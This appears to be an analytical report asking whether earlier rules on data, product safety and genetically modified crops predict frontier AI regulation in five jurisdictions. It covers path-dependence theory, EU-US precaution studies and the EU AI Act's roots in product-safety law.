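# Do earlier technology rules predict how the EU, US, UK, China and Japan govern frontier AI?

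## What regulatory inheritance is and how to test it

Regulatory inheritance is the reuse of legal powers, agencies, drafting templates and habits from rules on earlier technologies in rules on a new one. Forecasters often assume it will happen with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and their developers). They would normally start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. But governments have dealt with frontier AI for only a few years, so forecasters instead use the record of how the EU, the US, the UK, China or Japan treated personal data, dangerous products, telephone networks or genetically modified crops.

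One such forecast drew on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and changed privacy law well beyond Europe, an example of what scholars call the Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* recounts how the GDPR led observers to ask whether the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would spread in the same way. Some were asking in 2022, two years before the EU adopted the Act. The reasoning assumes, without stating it, that the AI Act shares whatever feature made the GDPR spread, and a forecaster can check that assumption only after identifying the feature.

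Rose (1990) set out a general version of this idea in political science in *Inheritance Before Choice in Public policy*. Rose argued that politicians entering office must accept the commitments of past governments, because laws, organisations and budgets carry those commitments forward. Rose tested how durable policies are using forty years of spending data on hundreds of British programmes. Page (2023), in *Inheritance, choice and change*, quotes Rose's summary that policy makers are "heirs before they are choosers". The claim about AI is bolder than the claim that an existing programme, such as a pension programme, can outlive several governments. It requires old commitments to shape rules on something that did not exist when governments made them.

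### Path dependence

The theory behind the claim comes from economics. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, defined a path-dependent sequence as one in which events far in the past, including accidents, can have an important influence on the outcome. David's example was the typewriter keyboard, which Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged so that the typebars would clash less often and Remington put into production. At the start of the 1880s, the US had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs without typebars were appearing. The inventors of touch typing then adapted it to Remington's keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because most offices owned it, which gave offices more reason to buy it. Each new user made the system cheaper for the next. Retraining typists grew more expensive while altering machines grew cheaper, so manufacturers changed their machines, and by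 the mid-1890s the industry was locked in to QWERTY.

The theory of path dependence can hold even if critics are right that QWERTY did not beat a better keyboard. David argued in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure.

David compared the process to drawing balls from an urn that starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Once the urn holds 60 red balls and 40 black, drawing another red raises the chance only from 60% to about 60.4%. The share of red therefore settles at a level that depends largely on the first few draws. Before the first draw, every level between 0 and 100% is equally likely. With stronger feedback, almost all the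 balls are eventually one colour.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, built a simple mathematical model of the argument. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time, in random order. Half the users prefer A by a margin *g*, and the other half prefer B by a margin *h*. Each earlier adopter of a technology raises its value by *r* for the first group and by *s* for the second. While neither technology is far ahead, users choose the one they prefer, so the lead shifts by one at random with each arrival. Once B's lead exceeds *g*/*r*, users who prefer A also choose B, and B gains every later user. The same happens for A once its lead exceeds *h*/*s*. One of these outcomes must eventually occur, but an observer who knows all the preferences and payoffs cannot predict which without knowing the order of arrival. Arthur (1989), in *Competing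 Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, added that rational expectations about what others will adopt can make lock-in worse.

Forecasters often take more from this model than it supports. It makes strong predictions only after lock-in and almost none before. Whether old rules predict AI rules therefore depends on whether a government is continuing a process that is already largely locked in or starting a new one, and the theory alone cannot settle that.

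David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extended the argument from technologies to institutions. He argued that shared historical experience gives people mutually consistent expectations, which let them coordinate without central direction. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argued that politics is especially prone to lock-in. New institutions are hard to set up, people learn to work with the ones they have, other bodies adapt to them, and everyone tries to back the arrangement that will last. Economists had objected that bad lock-in should be rare in markets, because investors profit from backing whatever is better in the long run. Pierson replied that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for it. A politician up for re-election in two years would also face the disruption of switching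 now, while a successor would get the benefit. Designers of institutions often make them hard to reverse on purpose, as with unanimity requirements in the EU and the supermajorities needed to amend the US Constitution.

Those barriers protect treaties and constitutions more than ordinary laws, so who may act is likely to be harder to change than what any particular rule says. Pierson also conceded that governments can sometimes force a switch from one path to another. The example is Britain's move to metric units, though the cost of switching was fairly low and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move at once.

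Scholars use "path dependence" to mean many different things, as Rixen and Viola complain in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*. In a broad sense, it means only that earlier events affect later ones, even when a government regrets how it handled one technology and does the opposite with the next. Pierson preferred a narrower sense, in which early choices tend to make later departures from them harder, narrowing the options. A test of inheritance needs this narrower sense because it lets a backlash against an old regime count as evidence against inheritance, while no evidence could count against it in the broad sense.

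### How old institutions take on new work

Lock-in explains why institutions persist, but AI rules are new, so a theory of inheritance also has to explain how institutions change while keeping much of their structure. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, distinguish four ways this happens. They expect the type of change to depend on how easily defenders of the old rules can block it and how much discretion the rules leave to those who interpret and enforce them.

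| Mode | What happens | Example | Most likely where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | New rules join the old ones | European governments added voluntary pensions alongside public schemes | Defenders can block repeal; rules leave little discretion |
| Drift | Rules stay the same while the world changes around them | Japan's ruling party neglected to move parliamentary seats to growing cities | Defenders can block change; rules leave much discretion |
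| Conversion | People put the same rules to new purposes | The YMCA turned from a religious mission into a community organisation | Defenders are weak; rules leave much discretion |
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Market institutions gradually pushed out state control in China | Defenders are weak; rules leave little discretion |

Conversion is the clearest form of inheritance, as when a regulator applies a twenty-year-old power to a chatbot. Displacement means there is no inheritance. Layering is harder to judge because small additions can accumulate until they change the logic of the original rules, and an analyst who looks only at the surviving text will overestimate continuity. Drift is easy to overlook because a legislature can change policy by leaving its old statutes alone, if AI moves activity outside their scope.

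### Five channels of inheritance

Existing powers are the quickest channel because regulators can use them without a new vote. A law against unfair refusals of credit applies whether a clerk or a model turned the customer down. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues more generally that sectoral rules cover automated decisions because they governed those decisions before anyone automated them. It also finds that none of these rules covers delegation across firms, so existing powers can leave a gap where the technology does something new.

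Agencies with staff are a separate channel, because officials can do much more with a law than its text suggests. Mahoney and Thelen cite the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress created in 1964 with deliberately weak powers. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law broadly. This produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world, which a forecaster reading only the 1964 statute would have missed. Among the five jurisdictions, the UK relies most openly on this channel. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes the UK's approach to AI as relying on existing sectoral regulators.

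Drafting templates save effort and keep a new law compatible with related laws. Similarly, new railway lines have nearly always taken the gauge of the lines they connect to, even where engineers favoured another, according to the economic history article *Path Dependence*. A law on AI in medical devices likewise has to fit with existing medical device law. Templates are the easiest channel of inheritance to document, because researchers can compare borrowed definitions and procedures with the originals.

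Constitutional limits determine who may legislate. The EU can act only where its treaties give it a power, and it has long used its power over the single market to regulate products. *Negotiating the EU AI Act* (Haziyev, 2025) lists removing market fragmentation among the main goals of the Commission's AI proposal. In the US, Congress and the states can both make law, so who regulates depends largely on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. These limits rarely change, but they are little help in predicting how strict a rule will be.

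The last channel is organised interests and courts. Companies, unions and campaign groups that formed around an older law still exist when a new technology arrives. Pierson reports that of the 40 American voluntary associations founded before 1900 that had enrolled more than 1% of the population, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades. Courts add precedents that bind later disputes. This channel need not favour the regulator, since an industry that won its lawsuits over one technology already has the lawyers and case law to fight over the next.

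### Four rival explanations

Old and new rules can resemble each other without any inheritance. They can also differ despite inheritance if something stronger overrode it. Any test has to consider four other plausible causes.

Competition between countries is one rival explanation, together with where the leading developers have their headquarters. A government whose own companies lead in AI has an industry to protect and people it can summon, while one without such companies can bargain mainly with access to its market. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) places the EU between American and Chinese "digital empires" and advises it against copying either. Haziyev's account shows how hard it is to separate this cause from inheritance. It traces France's position on the AI Act to both a centralised state tradition and the wish to cultivate European champions, either of which would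 have been enough to make the government wary of burdening its developers. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) doubt that rivalry alone explains why American, European and Chinese rules diverge, and point to differences in how each jurisdiction defines AI as an object of governance. Inheritance could also explain those differences, if officials describe a new technology in the terms of the laws they already administer.

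A shock is a sudden event, such as an accident or a leap in capability, that changes what governments are willing to do. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios which extrapolate current trends leave out such events, although a single catastrophe can permanently alter a society's course. A measure that follows an event within weeks and has no precedent in the jurisdiction's older law probably owes more to the shock than to inheritance. Even then, officials may use whatever existing power is most readily available, in which case inheritance still explains how they responded to the shock.

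Changes of government matter most where policy rests on executive acts. *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Matures* (2025) traces the US move from Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, to three orders of July 2025 on data-centre permits, export promotion and procurement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that the federal instrument changed twice in fifteen months, while sectoral statutes, state regulation and the risk framework from NIST, the federal standards institute, stayed in place. Forecasting the orders therefore required knowing who would win the election, which mattered much less for forecasting the statutes.

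When a country copies from abroad, its rules can resemble another country's earlier rules instead of its own. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) lists the usual routes by which policies spread: learning, competition, coercion and norms shared by professional communities. By its standard, establishing copying requires evidence of a link between the adopters, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance or common membership of a network. Similar wording is not enough, because governments that face the same problem with the same limited vocabulary may write similar texts independently.

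### The test

The test compares what a jurisdiction had done to regulate AI by December 2026 with what a well-informed person could have predicted from its older rules alone. Predictions may draw only on prior regimes, meaning the bodies of law for earlier technologies, and their enforcers, that were in place by the end of 2020. The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Any rule adopted after that, even one on another subject, might have been written with AI in mind or in response to the EU's draft, so its resemblance to AI rules would prove little. The drawback of this cut-off is that it excludes China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 and the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which many people would name first as laws related to AI regulation.

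Each case receives a score on five features.

| Feature | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | What kind of instrument carries the rules? | Statute, executive act or soft law |
| Target | What do the rules attach to? | Uses of the technology, or the technology itself (for AI, the models) |
| Timing | When do the rules bite? | Before release or after harm |
| Who decides | Which body takes the binding decisions? | For example an agency, a minister, a court or a state government |
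| Power to stop | Can an authority block or withdraw a model? | Yes or no |

Soft law means guidance and voluntary commitments that no court or agency can enforce directly. For example, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* finds that Japan relies heavily on guidance for industry.

Each of the five features scores 1 if it carried over from the prior regime, ½ if it partly did, and 0 if it did not, so a case can score at most 5. In an imaginary country, older statutes required a ministry to approve products for particular uses before sale and let it withdraw them afterwards. Regulatory inheritance predicts the same arrangement for AI. The country then passes an AI statute (1) that covers both models and certain uses (½) and applies only after harm (0). The same ministry enforces it (1) but needs a court's consent to suspend a model (½), so the case scores 3.

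The score measures continuity, not strictness. A country that never had the power to withdraw a product, and has no such power over models, scores 1 for that feature. Random guesses among three legal forms, and between two answers each for target, timing and power to stop, would average about 1.8 points (1/3 + 3 × 1/2), before counting any points for who decides. A total of 2 is therefore weak evidence of inheritance.

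### Limits of the test

Hindsight is the most serious problem. Anyone who writes the predictions in 2026 already knows the outcomes and can pick the ancestor that fits. Scholars disagree about the ancestry of the EU's AI rules. The standard account, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford did most to establish, places them in a European tradition of protecting fundamental rights. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, compare EU and US rules in five fields, from data privacy to misinformation, and conclude that the rights are mostly rhetorical cover for managing risk and keeping institutions stable. The first account would have predicted a law centred on what individuals can demand and contest, and the second a law centred on checks that companies must pass. The AI Act contains some of each, so both camps can claim afterwards to have been right.

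Data protection, product safety, telecoms and biotechnology are four candidate ancestors for the AI rules in each jurisdiction. If each had an independent 50% chance of matching the AI rules on some yes-or-no feature, at least one would match 15 times out of 16. The cut-off date does not prevent these chance matches. It helps to give reasons, from facts available in 2020, for expecting one ancestor to prevail over the others, and to admit when the older regimes supported different predictions.

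Five jurisdictions are also too few for statistics, even with the EU and the US each split into more than one case. The five features within a case are not independent either. For example, a country that relies on soft law will seldom have the power to stop a model. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* compares eight jurisdictions chosen for their variety, and warns that such a set cannot establish how common anything is worldwide. The same limit applies to these five. Total scores across all the cases can suggest which features tend to carry over, but not how often they would do so in Brazil or India.

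Finally, the cases influence one another. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. If neighbouring societies borrow customs from one another, ten societies with the same custom may amount to a single observation. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* finds transparency duties in the EU, the US and China, with the rules converging especially on labelling AI-generated content. Each government could have drawn on its own older law, the idea could have spread between them, or all three could have been responding to deepfakes at the same time. Where the record does not show which explanation is right, the similarity should count as only weak evidence of inheritance, even if older law in all three places would have predicted it.

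## Europe and America compared across 100 risks, and on genetically modified crops

Forecasting from the past would be easiest if each jurisdiction were strict, or lenient, about every technology. All of its older laws would then support the same prediction, and a forecaster would not have to decide which one the AI rules descended from. But Wiener (2003), in *Whose Precaution After All?*, argues that the common contrast between a strict Europe and a lenient America is a stereotype. As an example of the conventional wisdom, he quotes Pascal Lamy, then the EU's trade commissioner, who said in 1999 that Americans would allow a product if nobody had proved it risky, whereas Europeans would not authorise it if there was a chance of risk.

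Scholars in this debate call a policy precautionary if it regulates an uncertain risk early and strictly. The EU's treaties have based environmental policy on a precautionary principle since the early 1990s. The US never adopted a general precautionary principle, but much of its law is precautionary in practice. For example, regulators review new drugs before companies may sell them, and in the 1970s American courts upheld precautionary action on air pollution and endangered species. Official principles are therefore a poor guide to which side is stricter, so researchers have to compare the rules themselves.

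### A random sample of risks

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, made the most systematic comparison. Earlier authors had mostly studied one sector or a few prominent disputes and generalised from those. Hammitt and colleagues wanted a random sample of risks, but no list existed to sample from, so they spent about a year building one. They gathered 403 lists of risks, with 11,992 entries in total, from 252 sources, mostly academic research on how people perceive danger. They removed entries about other parts of the world and some that no government could regulate, such as a friend's failure to appreciate a gift. Merging duplicates left 2,878 distinct risks in 18 categories, from toxic substances to recreation.

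They then drew 100 risks at random. In *The Reality of Precaution*, Fabry and Garbasso (2014) list the sampled risks, which range from formaldehyde and oil refineries to snowboarding and horse riding. The sample resembled the full list fairly closely, although transport risks made up 13% of the sample compared with 8.2% of the full list, and the sample contained no construction risks.

For every year from 1970 to 2004, each risk scored +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers could not tell. If Europe regulated a chemical in 1980 and the US matched it in 1990, the chemical would score +1 for ten of the 35 years and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.29. The average therefore reflects how early each side acted as well as how strict its rules were. Two of the researchers scored all 100 risks separately and settled their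 disagreements by discussion. They also rated their confidence in each score from 0 to 3, so that guesses could count for less in a weighted average.

"Europe" here means Western Europe. The researchers looked at EU law and at national laws, starting with countries known for strict standards, such as Germany and Sweden. For America, they included state laws that came earlier or went further than federal ones. They compared the written rules and did not check enforcement.

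Averaged over all risks and years, the weighted score was +0.04 and the unweighted score was −0.02, neither significantly different from zero. In the weighted scores, Europe was slightly stricter in ten categories containing 68 risks, and the US in five containing 29. The only two statistically significant differences were in alcohol, tobacco and drugs (−0.56) and recreation (−0.13), where the US was stricter. In the unweighted scores, the US was also significantly stricter on pollution (−0.50). Europe's greater strictness on toxic substances and transport (both +0.15) could have been due to chance.

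The yearly scores moved slightly towards Europe. The weighted score was roughly flat until the late 1980s and then rose. On the unweighted score, the US led until the late 1980s and Europe led afterwards. By 2004 Europe's lead was still less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted score rose by 0.06 and the unweighted score by 0.12, equivalent to three to six of the 100 risks switching from an American lead to a European one. Ecological risks moved most, by 0.19 in the weighted scores, compared with 0.07 for health and 0.05 for safety. Some of the shift may not be real, because a research team based in America could find old American rules more easily than old European ones.

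The averages hide a lot of variety, which is clearer when each risk's whole history counts as one case.

| Relation between 1970 and 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equal throughout | 33 (12 of them for lack of information) |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| US stricter throughout | 9 |
| Moved towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Moved towards greater American strictness | 14 |
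| Went back and forth, or followed another complex path | 12 |

Of the 88 risks with information, 41 kept the same relation between Europe and America for all 35 years. Only six reversed completely, five of them from an American lead to a European one. The relation on a particular risk therefore often lasted, but it was much less useful for predicting the relation on another risk, which is what a forecast about a new technology has to do.

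The scoring favours a finding of parity, since a tie was the default whenever the evidence was thin or the rules were hard to compare. The scores are also relative, so if Europe and America had both doubled the strictness of a rule in the same year, their scores would not have changed.

### Vogel's reversal

The political scientist David Vogel (2003), in *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States*, argued that the US was often stricter than Europe from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and that the reverse was true afterwards. The US required catalytic converters in new cars under a 1970 law, while the EU did not do so until 1989. The US required environmental impact assessments in 1969 and the EU in 1985. After the thalidomide scandal, Congress made drug approval so demanding that nearly four times as many new medicines reached the British market as the American one during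 the 1960s. Vogel also cites a comparison of sites for liquefied gas terminals. California's criteria would have ruled out the site that Britain approved in Scotland, while Britain's would have allowed any of the proposed Californian sites, including Los Angeles harbour.

By the time he wrote *The Politics of Precaution*, Vogel dated the shift to around 1990. In a 2012 summary of the book, published under the same title in The Regulatory Review, he lists European restrictions on beef hormones, genetically modified crops, chemicals and hazardous materials in electronics as evidence for the later period. He gives three related causes. First, European voters became more alarmed about risks than American ones. Second, American politicians divided along party lines over regulation, while European leaders tied stricter standards to the growth of the single market. Third, American officials and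 courts increasingly demanded formal risk assessments, while Europeans gave more weight to precaution after several regulatory failures.

If Vogel is right, a long and consistent record can badly mislead a forecaster. A forecaster in 1985 would have had about two decades of evidence that America was more cautious than Europe, just as that was about to change.

### Cases that point in opposite directions

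*The Reality of Precaution*, a 2011 book by American and European experts, casts doubt on any such general shift. Fabry and Garbasso's summary of its case studies includes several pairs of closely related risks on which Europe and America took opposite positions.

The EU banned growth hormones in beef in 1985, while American regulators considered them safe. The US banned British beef over mad cow disease earlier than the EU did and kept the ban far longer. It also refused blood donations from anyone who had spent more than three months in Britain between 1980 and 1996, although no study had yet shown that human blood could transmit the disease.

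Standards for car pollution were similarly divided. American standards were stricter on lead, soot and nitrogen oxides, and European ones on carbon dioxide. The US acted first against chlorofluorocarbons, which deplete the ozone layer. It banned them in aerosol cans in 1978, and its consumption of the two main types fell by about 45% between 1974 and 1985, while Europe's rose by 10%. Europe then took the lead on greenhouse gases. European governments also pressed for precaution about dumping waste at sea, and the US about overfishing.

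These pairs are a problem for anyone who forecasts from the closest precedent. Hormones in beef and mad cow disease involve the same food, the same trading partners and many of the same officials, yet a forecaster who used one to predict the other would have been wrong about which side was stricter.

The book's contributors also found that electoral systems, liability law and the use of cost-benefit analysis did not predict which side would be stricter on a given risk. They found a better clue in psychology. People worry most about dangers they can easily recall, so a vivid event can lead to strict rules in the place where it received the most attention. On this account, such events explain much of what looks like a difference in national character. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, had already concluded that the particular risk matters more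 than broad differences between national systems.

### The 2013 exchange

The two sides debated each other in a 2013 symposium in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*. In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) set out and answered Vogel's objections. They accepted that both sides mostly agreed about individual cases, such as hormones, chemicals and climate change, but disagreed about mad cow disease. Vogel had left out the American blood-donation rule on the grounds that business did not cause that risk. Wiener and colleagues replied that farms, feed makers and blood banks are businesses.

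The main dispute was over sampling. Vogel said that the reversal thesis covered only important risks that companies pose to consumers and the public, so a sample of all risks could not refute it. Wiener and colleagues answered that Vogel had not sampled from this narrower group either, and that nobody could know whether his cases represented it. In their preliminary count, companies caused at least 80 of the 100 risks, directly or indirectly. All five reversals from America to Europe were among those 80, so leaving out the other risks raised the share of reversals only from 5% to 6%.

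Vogel also suggested that the shift would look larger if important risks were given more weight. Wiener and colleagues replied that tobacco and fine-particle air pollution, arguably the deadliest risks in either book, had both moved towards greater American strictness since 1990. They added that the 5 or 6% of risks moving towards greater European strictness would have to be many times more important than all the others for the thesis to hold.

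That last argument is weaker than it looks, because 5 or 6% is a net figure. In the 2005 data, 21 risks moved towards Europe and 14 moved the other way. If each of the 21 counted double, the shift over the period would rise from 0.11 unweighted to about 0.31, which is no longer trivial on a scale from −1 to +1. Nobody in the exchange had measured importance across the whole sample, so the dispute over weighting remained open.

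Frontier AI resembles Vogel's cases more than it resembles a randomly chosen risk, because companies build it, its risks are uncertain and voters have heard of it. Hammitt and colleagues have better evidence, but it covers a broader group of risks that includes horse riding. A forecaster who gives Vogel's cases extra weight should still remember how few of the business-caused risks showed a complete reversal.

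Both sides rejected the idea that a fixed national culture of risk determines regulation. This was a change of mind for Vogel, whose influential 1986 book had argued for distinct "national styles" of regulation.

### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified crops are the most commonly cited example of a lasting difference between Europe and America, and they also show how poorly an earlier reputation can predict the rules for a new technology. When the US set its policy in 1986, it had long regulated chemicals, cars and medicines more strictly than Europe. A forecaster relying on that record would have wrongly expected engineered crops to be harder to sell in America than in Europe.

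The White House instead published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which assigned the new products to existing agencies under existing laws. The Department of Agriculture would regulate plants that might be pests, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plants that produce pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) food. The White House reasoned that genetic engineering creates no special category of danger, so officials should judge a product by what it is and does, regardless of how it was made.

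In practice, the Department of Agriculture's power came from laws on plant pests, so its rules covered an engineered plant mainly when the developer had used genetic material from a pest, as many did. The rules did not cover some products of newer techniques that left no such material in the plant. In 2016 the department told a developer that its gene-edited, slow-browning mushroom needed no permit because it contained no genetic material from a pest.

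The EU wrote new law for genetically modified organisms. A 1990 directive, replaced by a stricter one in 2001, required authorisation for any organism whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not occur naturally. A plant therefore falls under the law because of how it was made, even if conventional breeding could have produced the same plant. Public opposition then made authorisation hard to get, and the EU approved no new modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. The US challenged this halt at the World Trade Organization.

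| Feature | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Policy statement applying existing statutes | Statutes written for modified organisms |
| Target | In principle, the traits and use of the product | Organisms made with particular techniques |
| Timing | Before planting outdoors, though FDA consultation on food is voluntary | Before planting or sale |
| Who decides | Three agencies, each in its own field | The Commission and member states, after a scientific assessment |
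| Power to stop | Yes | Yes |

The two systems differ most in the legal form of their rules, what the rules target and who decides. They are fairly close on timing, and authorities on both sides can keep a crop off the market. A forecaster relying on Lamy's contrast would have expected the US to wait for harm, which is wrong even for genetically modified crops, the case people most often use to support the contrast.

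In the 100-risk study, four of the 31 sampled risks on which Europe was stricter are versions of genetic engineering, each with a score of +0.29, so the sample includes much the same policy difference four times. Some of the risks on which the US was stricter also overlap, such as smog, air pollution and sulphur dioxide. The sample therefore contains fewer than 100 independent cases.

### What changed after 2020

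Gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species, challenged both systems. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that edited plants fell under the 2001 directive. This was a clear case of inheritance, because the judges applied an old definition to methods that barely existed when legislators wrote it.

The EU changed course in 2026 with Regulation 2026/1388, which creates two categories of edited plants (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026). Plants in category 1 have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once authorities have verified this, they treat the plants like conventional ones. Category 2 covers more complex changes and stays under the existing rules for modified organisms (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for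 plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides could not enter category 1. The rules apply two years after the regulation enters into force, so no earlier than July 2028.

The reform moves the EU part of the way towards the American principle of judging the product. It is also a case of layering, because the older rules still apply to everything outside category 1. Regnault-Roger and colleagues note that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no separate route. A 2020 forecast that the EU would keep treating edited plants as modified organisms would have held for six years before failing for an important group of them.

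The US took its own approach further in May 2020, when the Department of Agriculture exempted many plants that conventional breeding could have produced and began to assess the others by their traits. A federal court in California struck down the new rules in December 2024, and the older ones returned. Under these, a developer petitions the department to declare a plant "nonregulated". The department's plant-health service announced a new petition of this type, for engineered corn, on 9 November 2026, according to Bergeson's *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (2026). In August it had deregulated a chestnut tree engineered to tolerate blight. The decision frees the tree only from that service's own rules on engineered organisms, according to ISAAA's *USDA APHIS Deregulates Engineered American Chestnut for Blight Tolerance* (2026).

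### How confident to be at the start

The sample gives a rough base rate for whether the EU or the US will be stricter about a new risk. In the weighted scores that Fabry and Garbasso list, Europe was stricter on 31 of the 88 risks with enough information, the US was stricter on 36, and the two were equal on 21. Before considering anything specific to AI, a forecaster would therefore give about a 35% chance that Europe will be stricter. The drift after 1990 and the prominence of Vogel's cases justify raising this somewhat, perhaps to 50%, but not to the near-certainty with which people often say that Europe regulates and America does not.

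Predictions that rest on a specific law deserve more confidence than predictions that rest on reputation. If an existing statute plainly covers an AI product and an agency already enforces it, the forecaster is predicting that an existing arrangement will continue. Such predictions have a better record, since few risks saw a complete reversal in 35 years and both systems for modified crops have lasted a long time. The EU's product-safety law and American privacy and telecoms law each need to be judged separately in this way. The 100-risk study offers little direct help with them because it scored how early and strict rules were but did not compare their legal form or who made the decisions, and none of its 18 categories is devoted to data protection or telecoms.

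The evidence is also old, and it covers only two of the five jurisdictions. The International Risk Governance Council's *Transatlantic Patterns of Risk Regulation* (2017) compared regulation of food, cars, chemicals and medicines and again found rough parity, with differences in both directions. It describes the overall balance as running from 1970 to the present, but the figures come from the sample that ends in 2004. That sample counts Britain as part of Europe, so it gives no separate base rate for the UK, and it does not cover China or Japan.

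## The EU's high-risk AI rules and product-safety law

At the end of 2020, a forecaster relying on the EU's product-safety law would have predicted a binding EU-wide statute covering particular products and uses of AI. Companies would have to meet its requirements before selling a covered product. National authorities would enforce it and could order products off the market.

Data protection law supported much of the same prediction. The GDPR is also a binding EU-wide statute, and the national authorities that enforce it can ban a company from processing data. It differs from product-safety law mainly in that it covers personal data in almost any setting and usually lets companies start processing without an outside check. The rules on genetically modified crops suggested another model, in which the law applies because of the technique used and every product needs authorisation.

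Observers in 2020 had good reasons to expect the product-safety model to prevail. Medical devices, cars and machines already contained AI, and product law already covered them. The EU also had standard clauses in a 2008 decision, which the European Commission calls "a template for future product harmonisation legislation". In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper proposing that high-risk AI be checked before sale. The test excludes the White Paper because it was about AI, but its publication made this one of the easier forecasts.

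The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, bans a few practices and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems are part of products that already need an outside safety check, such as medical devices and lifts. The others are used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, including hiring, marking exams, credit scoring and policing. Separate rules cover general-purpose models.

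### How EU product law works

The EU's early product laws contained detailed technical rules, which took a long time to agree on and were soon out of date. In 1985 legislators began to write only "essential requirements" into law and leave the details to standards. The EU added common rules on testing and enforcement in 2008 and strengthened enforcement in 2019 (Deli-Vidács, *The Blue Guide*, 2024). The resulting system is called the New Legislative Framework, and *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) shows how closely the AI Act follows it.

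Essential requirements state what a product must achieve, but not how it must do so. For example, a toy must not have small parts that could choke a young child. The AI Act's equivalents cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

Harmonised standards translate these goals into technical specifications. The Commission requests them from European standards bodies, whose committees consist largely of engineers from industry. The standards are voluntary, but companies that follow them gain a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must treat their products as meeting the requirements the standards cover unless there is evidence that they do not. The AI Act offers the same presumption. In 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards in ten areas.

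Conformity assessment is the check that a product meets the legal requirements before it may be sold in the EU. Manufacturers of simple products do the check themselves. For riskier products, they must hire a notified body, a testing organisation that a national government has approved. Under the AI Act, AI in products goes through whichever procedure the product's own law requires. Companies can assess most of the sensitive uses listed in the Act themselves. The main exception is biometric systems such as remote face recognition, which need a notified body unless the developer has fully applied the standards.

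Once a product passes its assessment, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the two letters found on toys and phone chargers. It can then sell the product in every EU country. High-risk AI systems carry the same mark, in digital form if the system exists only as software.

Market surveillance begins once the product is on sale. National authorities investigate suspect products and can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall them. Under the AI Act they can demand technical documents and, if necessary, a copy of the system's code.

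Lewis and colleagues identify two ways the AI Act departs from older product-safety laws. It protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, which were the main concern of the older laws. It also covers one technology across many sectors, whereas each older law dealt with a class of products. This makes coordination harder. In Ireland, ten agencies share market surveillance under the 20 product laws listed in the Act, and another nine bodies protect fundamental rights.

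The extension to rights may be the weaker part of the design. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) doubt that conventional conformity checks can assess respect for human rights. A laboratory can measure how much current leaks from a kettle, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a hiring tool is fair.

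### A medical device under both laws

Software that marks possible tumours on lung scans informs diagnosis, so the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts it in class IIa or higher, and a notified body must assess it. That requirement alone makes it high-risk under the AI Act. For products, the Act relies on the older law's classification and has no separate measure of how dangerous the AI is.

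This reliance meant that an AI safety component could have counted as high-risk merely because the product it was in might cause radio interference and so needed an outside check. The EU fixed this in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Step | Medical Device Regulation | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Essential requirements | The software is safe and works as claimed, with clinical evidence | Representative training data, automatic logs, human oversight |
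| Standards | Existing standards on risk management and medical software | New standards specific to AI |
| Conformity assessment | A notified body audits the company's quality system and reviews its technical file | AI requirements become part of the same assessment |
| CE mark | The mark appears with the notified body's number | The same mark covers both laws |
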